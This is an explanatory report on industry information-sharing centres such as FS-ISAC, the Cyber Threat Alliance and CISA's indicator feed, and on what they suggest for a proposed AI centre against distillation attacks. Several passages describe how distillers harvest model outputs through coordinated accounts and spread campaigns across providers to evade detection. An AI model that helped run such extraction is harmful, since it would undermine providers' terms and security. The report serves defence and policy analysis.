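# Information-sharing centres for AI threats: what cybersecurity and finance show about detecting distillation attacks

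## What information-sharing centres are and why AI companies want one

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a member-run body, usually for one industry, that collects warnings about threats, analyses them and passes them on. US banks, electricity companies, water utilities and state governments all have one, and the National Council of ISACs, through which the centres coordinate, has 28 member organisations. Members often exchange indicators, which are specific, checkable signs of a threat, such as the network address an attacker used or a payment detail shared by several fraudulent accounts. US AI companies and officials now want a similar centre for AI. One threat they have in mind is the distillation attack, in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk, against the provider's terms, and uses them to train its own model.

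When a company blocks an attacker, the attacker moves on to the next company with the same tools, and that company has to work out from scratch what the first one already knew. Companies also learn of attacks at different times. When the "Love Bug" email worm spread around the world on 4 May 2000, some US financial firms with offices in Asia or Europe heard about it from colleagues there at three or four in the morning, according to testimony in the USIS Washington File's *Excerpts* (2000). The news wires had fairly accurate details by about half past eight. The firms that heard early were in a position to give others a few hours' warning.

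Competitors tend not to share information about attacks without outside encouragement. Gregory Baer, the assistant Treasury secretary who gave part of that testimony, told senators that a firm under a crippling attack does not instinctively publicise it to help its competitors avoid the same problem. Banks had strong reasons to defend themselves but weaker reasons to share what they learned, and Baer thought government could usefully act "as a facilitator".

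### How the US centres began

In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63*, usually called PDD-63, a plan to protect the country's critical infrastructure: power, banking, telecommunications, transport, water and emergency services. Private companies owned much of it, and Clinton wanted regulation only where the market had materially failed. He therefore told officials to "strongly encourage" these companies to create an information-sharing centre, and left its design to the owners.

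The directive sketched a centre that would gather reports from companies, remove sensitive information, and send the results to industry and to a new warning centre at the FBI, which would send back warnings of its own. Clinton suggested modelling it on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. It would have technical expertise and keep statistics on normal and abnormal patterns, but it would have no regulatory or police role. Companies would remain free to deal with the government directly. Clinton wrote of a single centre, but the federal government later asked each critical sector to set up its own, according to *About ISACs* by the National Council of ISACs.

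Banking was the first industry to act. The Treasury brought industry security officers and regulators together in October 1998, and by March 1999 an industry committee had made a centre a priority, largely because of worries about the Y2K date bug and signs of growing cyber threats. After what Baer called an "arduous period of technical, legal, and organizational negotiations", about a dozen large firms and industry utilities formed the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), which opened on 1 October 1999.

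Baer called the centre "an important experiment, but still just an experiment", and the response to the Love Bug worm justified that caution. Only a few members reported the worm, either because they were too busy dealing with it or because they assumed everybody knew, and the centre's paging system failed to reach all the members' contacts. FS-ISAC survived these early problems and is now a not-for-profit whose board is elected from its membership, as its *Who we are* page explains. It does not attribute data to a member without that member's permission.

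Other sectors followed at different speeds. Telecommunications had a centre by January 2000, and electricity and the fire services had theirs by that October. In January 2001 nineteen technology companies announced another, whose members included Microsoft and Oracle, described as "arch-rivals" in InternetNews's *Tech Companies Form Internet Security Center*. Centres for food, chemicals and water came in 2002, and those for state governments, public transit and real estate in 2003. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, listed fifteen centres by the middle of 2004, while agriculture and healthcare were still trying to organise theirs.

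These centres had no common legal form. Most were private entities, some, such as those for water and chemicals, belonged to trade associations, and the telecommunications centre was a joint body of government and industry. Their funding also varied, and came from tiered membership fees, association budgets, grants, contracts, and members' in-kind work.

In February 2015 President Barack Obama loosened the model further with Executive Order 13691 (Federal Register, 2015), which instructed the Secretary of Homeland Security to encourage information sharing and analysis organizations, or ISAOs. Congress had already defined this category in the Homeland Security Act of 2002. An ISAO can form around a sector, a region or "any other affinity", including a response to one emerging threat. It can be for-profit or nonprofit, and its members can be public bodies, private companies or both. According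 to a White House fact sheet, existing ISACs could count as ISAOs, and so could a single company that facilitated sharing.

The looser ISAO category is useful for AI because its wording easily covers a group of rival model developers worried about one kind of attack. These companies can pool warnings about distillation without first establishing that AI is a critical infrastructure sector. Such a group fits awkwardly into the ISAC scheme, which began with power grids and banks. An AI centre would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, as the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive noted.

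### What "government-facilitated" covers

"Government-facilitated" can describe very different arrangements. In the lightest, government only asks, as with PDD-63, which created no centre and required nobody to join one. Government can also provide money. GAO found that the Treasury had signed a $2 million contract to upgrade FS-ISAC, and that the Environmental Protection Agency had given the water centre $2 million, partly so that it could operate around the clock.

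Obama's order could not shield members from liability, because that takes legislation. The White House's *FACT SHEET* presented ISAOs as a framework for the "targeted liability protections" that the administration wanted from Congress. Congress enacted a version of these protections later that year in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act).

Fourth, government can share intelligence. Clinton told the FBI's warning centre to sanitise law-enforcement and intelligence material so that it could go to industry, and Obama's order gave ISAOs and their members a way to get security clearances. Finally, government can run the centre, or come close to it. An existing government coordinating body, the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications, became the telecommunications ISAC in early 2000, according to NSTAC, the president's telecommunications advisory committee.

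A centre can receive several of these and still belong to its members. The Treasury convened the founders of FS-ISAC and later paid to improve it, but financial firms govern it. A proposal for a "government-facilitated" AI centre is therefore vague unless it specifies which of the five it includes.

### Distillation and distillation attacks

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends prompts to the first model and trains the second on the answers, which gives it some of the first model's abilities. The developer can target particular skills by choosing the prompts. The technique is common and legitimate. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions. It also notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling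 its models.

A distillation attack uses the same technique without the provider's agreement. The attacker harvests a model's outputs on a large scale, against the provider's terms or access limits, to train a competing model. Some sources call this adversarial distillation, but their definitions differ. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* counts any "systematic and unauthorized use" of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another. CNAS counts only extraction for a foreign adversary or for entities under that adversary's jurisdiction or direction. A US start-up that systematically harvested a rival's outputs without permission would meet OpenAI's definition but not CNAS's, so a centre would have to decide whether its members may warn each other about such a company.

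In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic gives an example from its experience with its model, Claude. A user tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Plenty of honest customers might send something similar, so no single message reveals an attack. But when variations of that prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability, somebody is very probably building a training set.

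Protecting a model's weights does not prevent distillation. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and a thief who copies them has the model itself, so US companies have invested heavily in cybersecurity and insider-threat programmes to protect them. But a distiller needs only the model's answers, which the company sells to its customers. In the campaign that OpenAI disrupted in 2026, the operators got what they wanted by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or compromising a database. Much of the defence therefore consists of identifying which customers are distillers and cutting them off.

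A company can do only part of that work alone. When Anthropic bans an account in one of these networks, a new account replaces it. In some cases, other companies told Anthropic they had seen the same actors on their platforms. A distiller can also reach one model through several sellers. CNAS describes a campaign that queries GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, so each company "sees only a fragment of the broader effort".

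Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), reached a similar view in a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026. They accused six Chinese companies of campaigns against models including Claude, GPT and Gemini, and wrote that the companies deliberately spread their operations across providers to avoid "single-point detection". If the agencies are right, the problem is harder than the one the banks faced. The banks' attacker tries the next firm after failing at one, whereas a distiller may be at several firms from the start.

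The Trump administration proposed a formal body, the AI-ISAC, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and the three agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and the services that route requests between them to correlate what they see. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange some information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). According to Just Security, the companies have asked the government to address the antitrust worries that hold back cooperation on security. A bipartisan bill of July 2026 would let AI developers share threat information on distillation and other security risks without antitrust liability, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

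### Sharing, reporting and response

All of these are requests for information sharing, which people often confuse with incident reporting and incident response. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes the three. Information sharing is ongoing, depends on trust, runs in many directions and is meant to prevent future harm. In incident reporting, a company notifies an authority of an event that meets a set definition, generally because a law or order requires it, and the information flows one way. Incident response is the real-time work of containing an incident and recovering from it, done mostly by the affected company's own staff.

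Suppose OpenAI notices that a few hundred accounts, all paying with the same card, are sending variants of one prompt. Closing the accounts would be response, and notifying a regulator, if a law required it, would be reporting. Sharing would mean giving Google and Anthropic the card detail and the prompt pattern so that they can search their own traffic. This may be worth doing even before OpenAI is sure it has seen an attack. The Forum makes the same point about near-misses and other early signals, which it thinks voluntary channels handle better than mandatory ones.

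The Forum's members would bear the burden of any reporting law, so they have an interest in keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. Still, banking made much the same distinction long before frontier AI existed. In May 2000, the regulator of US national banks reminded them to report intrusions to the authorities using a Suspicious Activity Report, and referred them to FS-ISAC in the same guidance.

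If sharing a warning with a centre creates a duty to report, a company's lawyers will advise it to share less. AI developers have some reason to watch for this, because CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, is involved in both the plans for an AI-ISAC and a forthcoming rule on cyber incident reporting. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the CISA official who described the plans also promised news of the rule.

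## How a sharing centre handles a report, step by step

Suppose employees at a mid-sized US bank start receiving emails that appear to come from the payroll department. Each email has a malicious attachment and a link to a fake login page. The bank's security analysts want to warn the other members of FS-ISAC.

### Writing the report

The analysts protect their own bank first. They block the sender's address, the domain of the fake login page, and the attachment's hash, a short string computed from a file that works as its fingerprint. The report consists mainly of these indicators, which identify the attack, and a description of the emails and of what the malware does.

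The analysts leave out customer data and the names of employees who clicked. Another bank can block the fake login page without knowing whose password it captured.

FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* encourage members to report, among other things, phishing, attempted account takeovers, card compromises, unpublished software flaws and lessons from past incidents. A report should concern something that has happened to the member, another financial institution or a supplier. Members can discuss public news in the centre's chat, but it counts as a submission only if they can tie it to events at their own firm.

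### Choosing how far it may travel

Next the analysts give the report a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label, which sets how widely recipients may share it. A British government centre created the protocol in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, took over standardising it in 2015. The table combines the definitions in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* with the advice for sharing centres in CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022).

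| Label | Who may see the information | What happens inside a sharing centre |
|---|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients only | Nobody passes it on |
| AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation | Staff need the sender's permission before they send it to members |
| AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know | Staff may send it to members, but members may not forward it to each other |
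| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Staff and members may pass it on within that community |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Anyone may pass it on |

The choice between AMBER and AMBER+STRICT matters most for a sharing centre. If the bank marks its report AMBER, the staff can send it to every member straight away, but with AMBER+STRICT they have to ask the bank first. A GREEN report can be shared more widely than a sender might expect, because recipients may assume that "community" means everyone in cyber defence unless the sender defines it more narrowly.

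FS-ISAC uses its own variant, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*, which still calls the lowest level WHITE, the old name for CLEAR, and has no AMBER+STRICT. Under its AMBER level, a bank may share a report with an outside service provider that helps protect the bank, if the provider is bound by contract to keep it confidential. But CISA tells organisations to get the sender's permission before they share AMBER information with the company that runs their security.

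An AI centre would have to settle this point early. Amazon and Microsoft sell other developers' models through their clouds, so one company may be a developer's supplier, competitor and fellow member of the centre.

The Traffic Light Protocol has no legal force of its own, but FS-ISAC gives it some by including the rules in the agreement that members sign. Firms that leave must still respect the restrictions on what they received. A report sent without a label is treated as AMBER.

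### Submitting it

The analysts choose AMBER and submit the report. They can send it directly to the centre's intelligence staff, post it to a members' email list, or enter it in Share, the centre's platform for alerts. Submission is voluntary for every member.

Other members will not see the bank's name unless it agrees, but the centre knows who sent the report because its software verifies the originator. FS-ISAC's *End User License Agreement* calls this "authenticated and, when appropriate, anonymous" sharing. It keeps outsiders from planting false reports and spares the bank some embarrassment. In the rules for its separate forum for central banks and regulators, FS-ISAC also lists faith that a submission will pose no competitive threat among the "cornerstones of sharing".

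### Checking it and sending it out

If the analysts used Share, software extracts the indicators from their report and looks them up in outside databases and earlier reports. The lookup can show that another bank reported the same domain an hour earlier, so the staff can treat the two reports as one campaign. It may also find context, such as other attacks that used the same malware. If the analysts emailed the report instead, the centre's staff process it by hand before issuing an alert. In both cases an analyst assesses the submission.

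The centre then describes the attack in a common language, STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), so that thousands of different security systems can read the description. For the payroll emails, one STIX record would contain the attachment's hash and the date from which the indicator is valid. Another would describe the malware, and a third would link the two by identifying the hash as a sign of the malware. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* shows that STIX can also express how confident the sender is and carry the sharing label with the data. OASIS is the standards body that maintains STIX, which was originally based on a specification contributed by the US Department of Homeland Security (OASIS, 2021).

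Computers exchange these records over an encrypted web connection using a companion standard, TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information). Under OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021), a centre places its records in a "collection", and members' computers request them. OASIS planned a second service, "channels", through which a centre could push new records to members, but left it for a later version. A member with a TAXII 2.1 feed therefore learns of a new indicator only when its software next checks the collection.

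FS-ISAC offers members a STIX/TAXII feed and another based on MISP, an open-source sharing platform. It closes feed accounts unused for 90 days, presumably because some members sign up and never connect the feed to anything.

Feeds are fast but include little explanation. A bank can block the fake payroll domain by loading it into its email filter, but the attackers can register a new one the same afternoon. The centre's analysts therefore also write reports, usually as PDFs, on how attackers work and which methods are spreading. A person has to read these, but they remain useful after the attackers change their domain.

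FS-ISAC sends alerts to preset groups, which it may limit by region, membership tier or shared interest, so not every member gets every alert. Some sharing groups are small and closed from the start, so that members know who will see what they send. The ECB's *CIISI-EU Community Rulebook* describes one such group for European financial institutions. Each member has its own small MISP platform, which connects to a central one that only members can use.

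### Using it and reporting back

A second bank now receives the indicators. It could block them automatically, but any mistake in the original report would then affect every bank that did the same. If the first bank's analysts had wrongly listed a real payroll company's domain, employees at those banks could lose access to their payslips. Brown (2026), head of threat analysis at the security company Trinity Cyber, takes the recipient's perspective in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*. Brown argues that recipients still have to understand the evidence and its limits, and that this judgement matters more when sharing is faster.

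The second bank might therefore search its email logs before it blocks anything. If it finds the same message, it can report back with a STIX "sighting", a record that it has observed the indicator. The centre's staff can use sightings to see when a campaign is spreading and to help decide which indicators deserve attention.

Members also exchange information in the centre's chat service, on regional calls twice a month, and on special calls about urgent matters. Committees of members set a cyber threat level for each of three world regions.

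### Where the hours go

The times below are hypothetical because FS-ISAC's rules set no deadlines. They cover a slow route and a fast one for the payroll emails.

| Step | Slow route | Fast route |
|---|---|---|
| The first email arrives | 09:00 | 09:00 |
| Analysts identify the attack and block it at their own bank | 10:30 | 10:30 |
| The bank submits its report | 14:30, after a manager and a lawyer approve it | 10:45, under a standing permission |
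| The centre sends out the indicators | 16:30, after staff process an email by hand | 11:15, after software does most of the work |
| A second bank blocks the emails | 09:30 the next day, when an analyst reads the alert | 12:00, when its software next checks the feed |

The slow route takes 24.5 hours, compared with three for the fast one. On the slow route, the first bank spends four hours on approval, and the alert then sits unread at the second bank for 17 hours. The centre accounts for only two hours, so better software there would save at most that much if nothing else changed.

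Members save the most time by making decisions in advance. The first bank can agree with its lawyers which details analysts may share without asking, and the second can connect the feed to its filters and decide which indicators to block automatically. Missing reports and missed alerts had already hampered FS-ISAC during the Love Bug outbreak.

### The organisation behind the alerts

FS-ISAC had more than 5,000 members in 2024, according to the tax filing reproduced in Siviq's *Fs-Isac Inc*. Full membership is open to regulated financial firms and financial trade associations. Companies that sell security products can join on more limited terms and cannot use Share. US community banks and credit unions with less than $1 billion in assets can choose to receive only the most critical alerts.

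Regulators cannot use the members' channels, except for specifically authorised staff who need the information, for example to protect the regulator's own systems. Otherwise, a bank might worry that warning its peers would also reveal its own failings to its supervisor.

Dues depend on a firm's exposure to cyber risk, which FS-ISAC judges by criteria such as assets and revenue. Larger firms generally belong to higher tiers and get more benefits. Under FS-ISAC's 2025 benefits chart, top-tier firms have unlimited logins to Share, while Tier 6 firms have four. The automated feed costs extra in Tiers 4 to 6, so smaller banks are more likely to depend on somebody reading an alert, which is slower.

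Voting rights also depend on a firm's size. The filing describes nine tiers, and only members in the top five elect the board, which has 15 voting directors. Firms in the lower tiers can be elected to the board even though they have no vote in the election. No member can approve or reject the board's decisions.

ProPublica's *Fs Isac Inc* shows that the centre took in $50.9 million in 2024, up from $4.1 million in 2011, and spent $45.9 million. About 98 per cent of the 2024 revenue came from its services, and none came from grants or donations. Despite this growth, the centre lost money every year from 2018 to 2021, and at the end of 2020 its liabilities exceeded its assets.

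These figures overstate the cost of handling reports because the 2024 spending includes $4.8 million for conferences and meetings and $8.7 million in payments to affiliates. The largest item was salaries and benefits, at $21.2 million. Siviq puts the number of employees at 113, and the filing lists 33 staff outside the United States, mostly in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

Staff in several time zones make it easier to respond at night, and FS-ISAC can send urgent notifications to members' personal contacts in a crisis. But its rules do not commit it to a round-the-clock watch. A new centre that wants one would have to budget for the shifts.

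FS-ISAC has two liaisons to CISA, two to a scheme run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and a formal agreement with Europol, the EU's police agency. Through these links it receives government warnings to pass on to members. But it gives a member's report to a government partner only with that member's explicit permission, and even then it withholds the member's name.

### The Cyber Threat Alliance: contribute to receive

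The Cyber Threat Alliance, which works on different terms, is made up of security companies that compete for the same customers. When it had 26 members, they included Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec, according to SC Media's *Cyber Threat Alliance CEO and former White House cyber czar*. The companies began sharing informally in 2014 and set up a non-profit in 2017.

To prevent free-riding, members have to contribute in order to receive. Jenkins, writing as the Alliance's chief analytic officer in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it*, explains that an algorithm scores each submission, with credit for speed and for context, such as the technique an attacker used. A company must regularly contribute a minimum amount to get access to all the shared information. In an early interview with Computerworld, the Alliance's head, Michael Daniel, put the minimum at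 10,000 points a day. The security company SOCRadar later described a weekly minimum for its own membership.

The Alliance also attaches the contributor's name to every submission, so companies are accountable for what they send. The Alliance discourages them from including details about victims.

Jenkins reported that members shared more than 3.5 million indicators a month and could turn them into protection for customers within minutes. This is the Alliance's own account, and it doesn't show how many attacks were prevented. But the speed is plausible, because a security company can update its product once for all its customers, whereas each bank in FS-ISAC has to update its own defences.

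Members also show each other research before they publish it, usually 24 to 72 hours ahead. They shared more than 215 reports and blog posts this way in the programme's early years. This takes more trust than trading indicators, because a rival could publish first. Jenkins wrote that members tended to build on each other's work instead. Daniel hoped companies would stop competing over who had the most raw data and start competing over what they did with it.

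Like a bank, an AI developer that reports a distillation attack is admitting that somebody has targeted it, so it has reason to want anonymity. But FS-ISAC can hide a bank among thousands of members, while the Frontier Model Forum shares threat information among six companies. If one of them reported a campaign against Claude, the others would guess at once that the report came from Anthropic or from a cloud provider that sells Claude. Unless it gains many more members, an AI centre will probably have to assume, as the Alliance does, that everyone knows who sent what.

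## What sharing has achieved against cyber attacks

Attacks that a warning prevented are hard to count, because a bank that blocks a fake login page in time has little to report. Most of the evidence on sharing centres is therefore indirect, and some of the most favourable evidence comes from the centres themselves.

### The attacks on US banks in 2012 and 2013

In September 2012, attackers began launching distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks on the websites of large US banks. In a DDoS attack, many machines at once send a website more requests than it can answer, so real customers cannot get through. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers used thousands of web servers they had broken into. The campaign, known as Operation Ababil, eased after several weeks but then resumed, and it was still disrupting bank websites in May 2013.

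FS-ISAC warned its members near the start of the attacks. On 19 September it raised its threat level from "elevated" to "high", citing "recent credible intelligence" about possible DDoS attacks, according to a news report, *US finance sector warned of cyber attacks* (2012). The warning came late for some firms, whose websites had already had trouble. Others still had time to prepare, because the attackers typically targeted only a handful of the largest banks each week.

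Banks under attack told their competitors what had happened to them, which defences they had tried and which had worked. William Nelson, then head of FS-ISAC, described these exchanges in American Banker's *Security Incidents Forge A Band of Brothers*. He thought the groups had to be small and carefully chosen, because a call with 400 or 500 people would get nothing done. Unlike the alerts that FS-ISAC sends to thousands of firms, these exchanges let a bank in the middle of an attack get advice from people who had just been through the same thing.

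SecurityWeek called the exchange of attack details in the early weeks "rudimentary". Banks had always talked to each other about fraud, but mostly through their IT and security departments. Ashley Stephenson, head of the security company Corero, told SC Media that chief executives often "found out about attacks on the news". After the 2012 attacks, chief executives began meeting regularly with FS-ISAC and other industry groups.

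The government took longer to share what it knew. In spring 2013 the FBI gave one-day clearances to security officers and executives at numerous banks, then briefed them by video on classified intelligence about who was behind the attacks, according to Dark Reading's *FBI Briefs Bank Executives On DDoS Attack Campaign* (2013). By then the campaign had been running for about eight months.

It is unclear how much any of this reduced the damage. The account of banks helping each other comes from FS-ISAC's own chief executive. Radware's *Attacks on Large US Bank During Operation Ababil* (2013) is less encouraging. It describes a large bank that had been under attack since October 2012 and had been unable to mitigate the attacks. Radware sells protection against DDoS attacks, so it had reason to stress that existing defences were failing. But if that bank took part in the exchanges, its competitors'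 advice was not enough.

American Banker later concluded that the attacks had caused "little serious harm". This is weak evidence that sharing helped, because the attackers only wanted to stop the websites from working. They might have done little lasting damage even if the banks had not shared information.

### Two later cases

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general gives a more recent example in *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022). In the SolarWinds compromise, intruders hid malware in updates to widely used network-management software. Organisations shared indicators and information about the malware, which led CISA and a US military cyber unit to analyse its variants and trace their origins. The inspector general presents this as a way to prevent future incidents but doesn't identify an attack it stopped. The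 inspector general was otherwise critical of federal sharing, which makes the example more credible than a centre's own success story.

Better data exist for the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group that formed during the pandemic and compiled a list of malicious domains for others to block. Bouwman and Le Pochat (2022), in *Helping hands*, found that existing abuse-detection systems had already detected 58.4 per cent of the domains when the coalition listed them, but only 25.1 per cent of those related to COVID-19.

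So about three-quarters of the COVID-19 domains were new to those systems, compared with about two-fifths of the whole list. The volunteers added the most when they concentrated on a new threat that the established systems did not yet cover well. Distillation attacks might be similar, since few security products are designed to detect them. However, the comparison measures only whether a warning was new. To be useful, the warning also had to lead someone to block the domain before a victim clicked on it.

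### The federal feed

CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 so that government and companies could exchange indicators in real time. Participation is free and voluntary. A participant's computer sends CISA an indicator in STIX format, and software checks it for personal information and passes anything doubtful to a person for review. CISA then removes the sender's identity and shares the indicator with other participants' computers. CISA keeps one collection for federal agencies, one for all participants, and a much smaller one for organisations that sign a further agreement.

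The figures below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), except the 2016 volume, which comes from DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020).

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | Nearly 0.2 million |
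| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Participation in AIS fell by 65 per cent between 2020 and 2024. The number of indicators also collapsed, but had almost returned to its peak by 2024, so AIS appears to have recovered if judged by volume alone.

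However, the volumes are a poor guide to what AIS achieved. The inspector general tried to verify the 2019 and 2020 figures but could not confirm them. CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases, and in 2018 the agency had shut down the dashboard that produced such reports because it was short of staff. CISA also gave the auditors two diagrams of the system that showed the data flowing in different ways.

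A few contributors also accounted for most of the swings in the number of indicators shared. In 2022 a federal agency that had shared about nine million indicators stopped taking part, and the federal collection shrank by 99 per cent. In March 2024 a private cybersecurity platform joined and began forwarding indicators from its own customers. It supplied 89 per cent of that year's public collection and 83 per cent of the federal one.

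Those percentages come to about 4.4 million indicators in each collection. The two figures are so close that the total of 10.3 million probably counts most of these indicators twice. Without this one company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, not far above the 1.1 million of the year before, so almost all of the apparent recovery came from a single new member.

DHS OIG found that only two of 188 AIS participants shared an indicator in 2017, and only nine of 252 in 2018. The inspector general considered this the main obstacle to better information. Unlike the Cyber Threat Alliance, CISA did not require participants to contribute, and it was trying to attract as many as possible.

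### Why recipients found the feed hard to use

In the 2020 audit, 11 of the 17 participants who gave feedback said the indicators lacked the context they needed to decide what to do. Six said they had to add information from other sources, and five called the programme effective or helpful. These are small samples, but the eight participants interviewed for the 2022 audit generally also complained about the lack of context.

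Suppose a hospital receives a network address from AIS with no note of what it did, when anyone last saw it or how sure the sender was. If the address belongs to a criminal's server, the hospital should block it. But the criminal may have given it up months ago, and a legitimate company may be using it now. The hospital's analysts have to check which is true, which takes much of the time the automated feed was supposed to save.

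Companies told the auditors that some indicators in the public feed were false positives that later turned out to be known, harmless addresses or files. CISA responded by improving its "allow list", which keeps such items out of the feed. An upgrade in March 2022 added more fields for context and a score that shows whether other sources available to CISA support an indicator. Recipients can use the score to decide which indicators to block automatically.

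CISA had also put few people on the programme. In 2017 and 2018 it had no dedicated staff for AIS, and the time the manager spent on it fell from 50 to 20 per cent of working hours. CISA lost two contractor posts in August 2021 when their funding ended. Smaller agencies and companies could write a report and email it but lacked the staff and software to convert it into the format AIS accepts. Some federal agencies were willing to share with US companies but not with the foreign participants who could see the same feed.

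The inspector general's 2024 audit found that CISA had no outreach strategy to recruit organisations that would supply data, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The auditors also found that information on the programme's funding was missing, The Record reported. CISA began work on a recruitment strategy that September, but had not finished it when the auditors returned for their 2025 report.

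By then CISA officials no longer saw the number of indicators as the main difficulty. Participants had told them they could cope with the volume but could not easily pick out what applied to their own sector. Some had limited space on their security devices, so they preferred smaller sets chosen for their industry. This is an argument for sector centres, whose staff know what systems their members run. It also suggests that an AI centre should not send every suspicious address to every member.

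The remaining users may well value AIS. The private participants who spoke to DHS OIG's auditors in 2025 called it useful and effective. But the auditors had asked 135 participants for their views and only ten replied, none of them federal. Participants who had stopped using the feed, or never connected it properly, were probably less likely to reply.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants. The cost per organisation protected is lower, because some participants are sharing centres or security companies that pass indicators on to their own members and customers. CISA told the auditors that it had no near-term plan to close AIS and promised to finish evaluating the programme's costs and benefits by the end of June 2026.

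CISA did close its classified programme, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, in December 2023. The programme gave a small number of critical infrastructure companies indicators that the government considered too sensitive for AIS, 2,315 of them in 2023. CISA shared no classified indicators in 2024, having concluded that they cost more in technology and staff than any presumed successes justified. Companies often ask government for its secret intelligence, and CISA's experience suggests they may gain little from it.

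GAO takes a more favourable view of the federal tools. Its *Implementation of CISA 2015* credits the 2015 Act with the development of automated sharing, and says that organisations outside the federal government previously had no readily available method for sharing. That seems too strong, since FS-ISAC had been passing on warnings since 1999. GAO also lists fixes that CISA had made or planned by 2023. CISA had agreements with 15 threat intelligence companies to make the federal tool easier for agencies to use, and it planned to make the unclassified parts of classified warnings easier to extract.

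Complaints about data sharing have continued despite these repairs. In November 2026, a decade after AIS began, GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that several experts from government, industry and academia saw insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI. Better sharing of threat information is one of the report's 16 policy options. These experts' opinions do not show how many attacks better sharing would stop.

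### What different threat feeds contain

Researchers have also compared threat feeds directly, mostly open feeds, which anyone can download, and commercial feeds, which security companies sell. These feeds differ from member-run centres, but they carry the same kinds of indicator, and members of centres often use them too.

Threat intelligence feeds have surprisingly little in common. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an average overlap of no more than 4.5 per cent, even between providers that offer similar types of intelligence, citing a comparative analysis of sources in *Reading the Tea leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019).

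Providers can report very different indicators even when they track the same attackers. *A different cup of TI?* (2020) compared two leading commercial vendors with each other and with four large open feeds, and found almost no overlap. For the 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, an average of only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent of one vendor's indicators also appeared in the other's feed.

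When both vendors did list the same indicator, one listed it an average of a month after the other. By then the attacker may have switched to a new address.

Low overlap is partly an argument for sharing, since pooling the lists gives every member indicators it lacked. But two lists that barely overlap have probably both missed a great deal, so even the combined list may be far from complete. A centre that waits for a second member to confirm an indicator before sending it out would also hold back nearly everything.

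It isn't clear whether AI companies would find as few matches as the security vendors did. They should find more if a distiller uses the same payment card or prompts at several providers. But a distiller who knows that the companies share information can use different cards, which would reduce the number of matches.

*A different cup of TI?* also drew on interviews with 14 security professionals who used commercial threat intelligence. Poor coverage troubled these customers less than the researchers had expected. They mostly judged the intelligence informally, and cared more about saving their analysts' time than about detecting as many threats as possible. A short, well-explained list could be worth more to them than a long one, which is consistent with the complaints about AIS.

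### Whether indicators arrive in time

Kodituwakku and colleagues measured how long indicators take to appear after a software flaw becomes public. They chose six flaws from 2023 that were rated critical because they were easy to exploit and could do serious damage. For each flaw, they collected the network addresses and domains linked to attacks from 16 open and commercial providers, and recorded when the providers published them.

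| Product with the flaw | Days until first indicators | Indicators eventually published | Share in the first batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOVEit Transfer | 30 | 149 | 44% |
| Ivanti Endpoint Manager Mobile | 12 | 23 | 78% |
| Barracuda Email Security Gateway | 8 | 31 | 38% |
| Axis License Plate Verifier | 3 | 16 | 68% |
| Metabase | 2 | 63 | 79% |
| PaperCut NG/MF | 2 | 18 | 39% |

A company relying on these feeds to protect MOVEit, a file-transfer product, would have had no addresses to block for a month. Five days after the first batch, providers published a new set of addresses, which raised coverage from 44 to 98 per cent. The paper compares this pattern to an epidemic, with a slow start, a surge and a long tail, although the first batch was already large for several of the other flaws.

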